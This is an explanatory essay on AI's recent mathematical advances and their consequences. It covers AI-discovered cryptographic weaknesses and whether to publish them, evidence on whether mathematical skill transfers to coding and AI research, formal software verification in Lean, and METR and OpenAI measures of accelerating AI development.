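The December findings support the claim of practical effects better than the factoring records do, even though outsiders know far less about them. The companies report learning something new about the mathematics behind systems in daily use, and they changed their plans because of it. Bringing a migration forward by several years is expensive, so the decision is better evidence than a prediction in a press release. The factoring records show that agents can make known methods more efficient, which is useful but isn't a benefit of solving open problems.

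So far the only effect has been new deadlines, and nobody has reported a finished migration or a prevented attack. Hurst thinks the NSA may be urgent simply because it knows how slowly government systems change and expects AI to find more surprises. The companies' timetables are therefore better evidence than the NSA's warning, because the companies know what they found.

Not every result in cryptography has immediate consequences. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on module lattices, the kind of mathematical structure that underlies NIST's post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than previously known attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The attack matters for how security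 would grow if engineers scaled the standards up.

Anthropic said the work had left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two main standards over the long run. CIRG recommended continuing the switch, because delay would leave people relying on systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they are withholding are unrelated to these papers.

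### Who finds a weakness first

In most of mathematics, a new theorem does little harm whoever proves it, but in cryptography a discovery can protect people or expose them, depending on who makes it. A defender who finds a weakness can replace the system before anyone attacks it, while an attacker can keep the weakness secret and exploit it to read messages or forge digital signatures, which computers use to check that a website or software update is genuine.

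If a company switches in the middle of 2027 instead of at the end of 2030, an eavesdropper has three and a half fewer years of vulnerable traffic to record. The company cannot protect traffic that somebody has already stored. The NSA also warns that some devices may need new hardware before they can use different signatures. Better algorithms are already available for most people, and *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advises them to keep their software up to date.

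The value of the warning depends on how soon someone else would have found the same weakness. If that would have taken 30 years, organisations could have switched at the planned pace, and the discovery mainly created a dangerous secret and an expensive rush. If another laboratory was a few months behind, the warning could prevent serious harm. Anthropic and OpenAI stress that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Both companies found weaknesses in recent months, which makes an early rediscovery more plausible, though they have not said whether they found the same ones.

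An intelligence agency may also have already known about the attack. Wang (2026) suspects so in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, but this is speculation. Soghoian raises the same possibility and notes that only people with access to classified information could say whether it is true. If the agency did know, disclosing the attack years ago would have allowed a slower and cheaper migration.

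### Arguments for and against publishing

Cryptographers usually publish attacks because they trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that such testing makes cryptography stronger and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) makes a similar case against limits the NSA is reportedly considering on AI research in cryptography.

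Publishing an attack is easiest to defend when nobody relies on the system yet. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is choosing its next generation of algorithms.

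Publishing the December methods would be much riskier. Anyone with enough computing power might be able to use them, and replacing the affected systems takes years. Even confirming which algorithms are weak would show attackers where to look. Knowing that a result is possible may also help others reach it. After OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, researchers who knew a counterexample existed got a public model to draft a similar one.

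Secrecy has drawbacks too. Soghoian worries that people without solid information will rush their upgrades, which costs more and can take important systems down. An engineer choosing a temporary replacement would also get conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while Valsorda thought RSA might serve as a stopgap. Tsai notes that hours after the NSA's warning, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses.

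In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the rumours that preceded Anthropic's lattice papers, and thinks journalists and commentators should have waited. Anthropic had privately given the results to several cryptographers on 16 November, and their assessment was ready when Anthropic published the papers two weeks later. This arrangement worked well for an attack with no practical use, but experts can't publish a full assessment of a practical attack without helping attackers.

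The best compromise for the December findings is probably to withhold the methods until most critical systems have switched, but tell engineers as early as possible which replacements are safe. The companies have told them only that the post-quantum standards are safe, so organisations that can't adopt those yet still have to guess which older algorithm to use.

### Judging ability from a secret result

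A withheld result is much weaker evidence of what AI can do than a published one. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A method that only makes an attack faster is harder to check, even with a Lean proof.

Outsiders have no code or proof to check for the December findings. The British agency confirmed that the discovery is valid, so the claim is unlikely to be invented or mistaken. But outsiders don't know how much the researchers contributed, what the search cost or how many other algorithms the models failed to weaken. The published lattice work was more informative about failures, since Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers.

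If the companies published an encrypted copy of their results now, as First Proof's organisers did with their solutions, they could later prove that they had the results by the publication date. This would not show that the results were correct. The companies could also solve a public challenge without revealing their method, but that would identify the weak algorithm. Mathematicians cannot reuse a secret technique, so for now the findings do not add support for the technique claim.

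## Whether the ability carries over to software and AI research

Most of the theorems described so far have no use outside mathematics, but OpenAI argued in May that a model that can keep a long proof consistent will also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. If so, even a proof with no applications suggests that the model that found it will be useful in other fields. Most of the evidence on whether the ability carries over comes from software and AI research, which are among the fields most like mathematics.

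### Why OpenAI's researchers value mathematics

In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI points out that a proof can take days or years of consistent reasoning, and that one mistake ruins it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can reason about as well as people in most fields, would need the same consistency.

Small error rates matter a great deal in long arguments. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes a 100-step argument without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-step argument about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.99 per cent per step, it completes the 1,000 steps about 90 per cent of the time. Real models can go back and correct themselves, so the steps are not independent. But a model that often produces long, correct proofs must make very few mistakes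 or be good at finding them, and either ability would help with a large piece of software.

Mathematics also gives clear feedback. OpenAI's *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, a podcast episode with Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, presents mathematics as an ideal benchmark for following the models' progress over the past four years. Ryu's own result on Nesterov's method shows how useful quick feedback can be. He had spent more than 40 hours on the problem without AI and made no progress. With ChatGPT he solved it in 12 hours over three evenings, catching the model's errors and steering it towards promising ideas. An expert in another field could work the same way if they can recognise mistakes quickly.

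OpenAI had wider aims for its mathematical work from early on. Scientific American reports that the three-person team behind the company's model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wanted a system that could evaluate ambiguity and nuance. The team chose general-purpose training methods over specialised mathematical tools, according to *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

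But a training method can work in many fields even if the ability it produces in one doesn't carry over to the others. If a company has to retrain its model for medicine, success in mathematics shows that the training method works, but the company still needs a way to score medical answers. The ability has carried over if a model trained on mathematics gets better at medicine without further training.

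### What other work lacks

The main objection is that most other work lacks the clear feedback that makes mathematics good for training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article on this question. Companies have improved their models at mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is harder when nobody can define success or when success takes years to recognise, as with choosing a new research direction.

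METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tested models on both kinds of work. It measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. By this measure, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete had been doubling about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure and added longer, more open-ended tasks.

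The models did much worse when a task called for judgement. When they were asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and people's own judgements set the standard in both. Still, the results suggest that skill at proofs does not automatically bring good judgement.

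Mathematical research also needs judgement, which complicates the objection. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who in July 2025 listed the obstacles to good autonomous research by AI as long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Litt thought the same obstacles kept AI from doing many other jobs. Models have since solved hard open problems with little guidance, so they have probably overcome some of these obstacles, in particular the need for consistency over a long argument, which supports OpenAI's argument. Unclear rewards remain an obstacle, because most jobs lack the precise definition of success that a famous conjecture provides.

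AI's uneven progress across fields is also evidence that mathematical ability carries over only partly. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson* introduces mathematics as a preview of what AI will do elsewhere, on the grounds that AI has improved much faster in mathematics than in other fields. If mathematical ability carried over fully and immediately, those fields would not be so far behind.

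### A model trained only on mathematics

The direct way to test the claim is to train a model on mathematics alone and see what else improves. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model from Alibaba. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics questions in two ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. Here a larger model wrote the solutions, and the team kept only those that reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own solutions instead of another model's, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The only feedback is whether each answer was right. If the model gets a question right in two of eight attempts, training shifts it towards what it did in those two.

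The table gives percentage scores before and after training. The team fine-tuned two versions, and the table shows the one trained on longer worked reasoning.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
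| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions about a conversation or text (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning produced similar gains in mathematics but had very different effects on other skills. After reinforcement learning, the programming score rose by more than a third, although the model had practised only mathematics. After fine-tuning, the programming score fell by about a quarter, and the model became much worse at following instructions. No one could have predicted either change from the mathematics scores alone.

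Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models and found the same pattern. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept or improved their other skills more consistently, whatever their size or design. The existing models differed in many other ways, so the experiment with a single base model is stronger evidence.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than fine-tuning does, because it builds on solutions the model could already produce. On mathematics questions, the team found that reinforcement learning mainly changed how likely the model was to choose logical words such as "but" and "so", while fine-tuning also changed this for many words unrelated to the task. The changes the team measured in the model's internal activity fit the explanation less well. On the tests that needed little reasoning, the internal activity of the two versions in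 the table had moved almost equally far from the original model's, but their scores were far apart.

The transfer was also smaller than the study's summary figure suggests. Huan and colleagues divide the average percentage improvement on other reasoning tests by the average percentage improvement in mathematics, which gives about 80 per cent for reinforcement learning. Most of that comes from the planning test, where the score rose sixfold from a very low start. Without that test, the figure is about 15 per cent. All the trained versions scored between 65 and 70 on planning, so the original model may have been able to plan but failed to give its answers in the required form. The improvement of about 11 points in programming is stronger evidence of transfer.

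The experiment shows that training on mathematics can improve a model's performance in other subjects. The team trained no version on programming or science alone, so the experiment cannot show whether mathematics works better than those subjects. The training questions also had known answers that a program could check, and learning from them may improve a model's programming for reasons that have little to do with settling an open conjecture. Finally, results from a model with 14 billion parameters are a poor guide to how the much larger models of late 2026 respond to training.

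### Why scores that rise together prove little

Much of the public evidence on the largest models is that their scores on different tests rise at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress, including an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, a general index of ability and METR's measure of task length. Epoch AI fitted different curves to the earlier data and checked which best predicted later results. Three of the four, including the mathematics index, showed strong evidence of speeding up. Epoch AI links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

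Models that are better at mathematics can also be better at other tasks without the mathematics being the cause. Suppose a company trains a small, a medium and a large model on the same mixture of text. They score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 25, 50 and 75 in programming. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated because the larger models are better at both, even though the share of mathematics in the training was the same for all three.

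Companies train reasoning models on mathematics and programming together, so scores in both would rise even if practice in one did nothing for the other. A general index that includes mathematics tests will also partly track a mathematics index just because the two overlap.

Such correlations are still useful for prediction. If mathematics and programming scores have risen together across many models, a new model with a high score in one will probably do well in the other. The prediction fails when a company changes its training, as with the fine-tuned version of Qwen3, which gained 39 points in competition mathematics and lost eight in programming. It could also fail if a company trained a model heavily on mathematics to get publicity.

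### How a program's correctness becomes a theorem

Software is where skill at proofs has its most direct use, because a claim about what a program does can be a theorem. Here is a small program in Lean that takes money out of an account, together with a claim about it:

```
def withdraw (balance amount : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  balance - amount

theorem withdraw_correct (b a : ℕ) : withdraw b a + a = b := by
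  sorry
```

The theorem is that the new balance plus the amount withdrawn always equals the old balance. This is false, so nobody can replace the "sorry" with a proof. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so withdrawing 5 from an account that holds 3 leaves 0, and 0 + 5 is not 3. The customer receives 2 more than the account held. A programmer who tried only a few ordinary cases, such as withdrawing 20 from 100, would not find the error.

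One response is to change the program to refuse such requests. Another is to add to the theorem the condition that a is at most b, after which the proof takes one line. The theorem is then true of every withdrawal that meets the condition, which no amount of testing could establish, but it no longer covers the faulty case. The program is unchanged, and the customer can still take 5 from an account that holds 3.

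A weak statement can be just as misleading as a narrow one. A programmer might prove that a withdrawal never increases the balance, but a program that empties the account on every withdrawal also satisfies that theorem. AI can make proofs much easier to produce, but somebody still has to decide what the software should do and state it completely.

Before language models could help, the proofs alone took a great deal of work. In 2009 a team in Australia announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program has fewer than 10,000 lines of C, but the work took roughly 20 person-years, more than most companies could justify for ordinary software.

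Harmonic, the company behind the AI prover Aristotle, aims to verify all safety-critical software, such as the programs that control aircraft, according to a Sequoia Capital podcast episode with its founders, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim. Sequoia is an investor, and the episode describes an ambition rather than a result.

At least one example involves widely used software. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described how Claude had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, which is the sort of guarantee that users of such a library want. But a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, so tests are still needed to check that files get smaller. The proof also covers only the Lean version, while most programs that use zlib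 still run the original in C.

The proof checker con-leche was also a good candidate for verification because it has a simple requirement, that it must never accept a false proof. Compressors and ciphers have similarly simple requirements. Nobody can write such a short specification for a web browser or a hospital's records system, because users disagree about what they want and change their minds. Even short mathematical statements can be written incorrectly, as many in Google DeepMind's collection were, although those could be checked against published sources.

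Skill at formal proofs carries over well to the parts of software that people can specify precisely, partly because writing a Lean proof is a form of programming. There is less reason to expect it to help with deciding what to build.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, its effects could spread much further, because better models would help build still better ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated how much AI had sped up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI.

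METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of a general index of ability, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses the data. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's released models could also fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.)

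METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and stresses how uncertain this is. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the speed-up. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

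In its published conclusions, METR attributes the speed-up to AI assistance as a whole, which includes writing code and running experiments, and does not connect it with mathematical ability. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the assessment doesn't show whether the models improved as quickly at messier work.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) tries to calculate, in several steps, what a doubled pace means for individual researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

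A model's ability depends on computing power and on how well algorithms use that power. If both contributed equally to past progress and computing keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the overall pace would take about ten times as much labour.

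Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own calculated result. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people judge their own productivity poorly and her result depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and experiments. The calculation still explains how AI could make researchers several times faster while the models improve only twice as fast.

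OpenAI's internal data suggest that AI agents still need a lot of help. In October, its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). OpenAI released its 372 results on open problems that same month. The agents and the mathematical model may not have been the same system, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a company can have a model that settles famous conjectures while its agents fail at more than half of these tasks when working without help.

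Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap for longer tasks. He compared the length of tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length forecasters would predict from benchmark scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. At those ratios, an agent predicted to complete 40-hour tasks reliably would in practice manage tasks of about an hour. Critics who doubt that the ability carries over would expect this gap, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, which real research tasks often lack.

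### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI published a different measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. He wants the measure to support shared safety standards.

A language model spends most of pretraining, its first stage of training, learning to predict the next token in a text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The loss is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of one, and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if it gives each a probability of one half.

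OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that was not in their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, this means the models typically assigned the correct token probabilities of 37 and 40 per cent, respectively. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47 per cent, "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics".

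*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the earlier rate, a decrease of 0.156 would have taken about seven years.

Pachocki's remark about mathematics is the closest that either company comes to connecting the speed-up with mathematical ability, but in his account better prediction came first and the mathematical results followed. The published figures don't show that skill at mathematics then lowered the loss. Pachocki instead uses mathematics as a precedent, and writes that a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

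Loss is also an incomplete guide to mathematical ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had only a slightly better loss than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. Yet GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 728, which was far beyond GPT-4's ability. Most of that improvement must have come from later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length. OpenAI's measure leaves out these stages, where mathematics is most useful because it gives clear feedback.

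Others question the sharp bend in the curve. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A model with longer tokens has more to predict in each one, so its losses are not directly comparable with those of earlier models. But this change came well before the bend in February 2026, so it can't explain the bend by itself. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries that the curve's shape may come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small.

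### What Patel and Erdil expect

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the fullest argument that AI's progress in mathematics will carry over to AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed his mind after watching AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks the resulting faster research would produce systems at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

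The argument is strongest for the parts of AI research that resemble AlphaEvolve's work on Google's data centres. A computer can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss or whether a program runs faster, so a model can try many ideas and keep the best. But testing an idea at full scale takes an expensive training run, whereas checking a proof takes almost no computing. Researchers also have to decide which ideas to test at full scale, and models were weak at this kind of judgement in METR's November tests.

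Patel accepts part of this criticism in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he replies to a reader who uses AI at work every day and does not see the progress Patel describes. Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. His forecast therefore assumes that models can first automate AI research and that this research will then give them the abilities they lack, not that mathematical ability carries over directly to other jobs.

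In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gives about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50 per cent. Both men thought their estimates were not very far apart, and that even a 20 per cent chance justifies serious preparation.

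Erdil and Kokotajlo make very different forecasts despite knowing about the same mathematical results, so those results are evidently compatible with both. Erdil also made predictions that people can check sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will be able to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Games have scores that measure success, somewhat as proofs in mathematics can be checked, but folding laundry would extend AI's abilities to work where a proof checker can't help.
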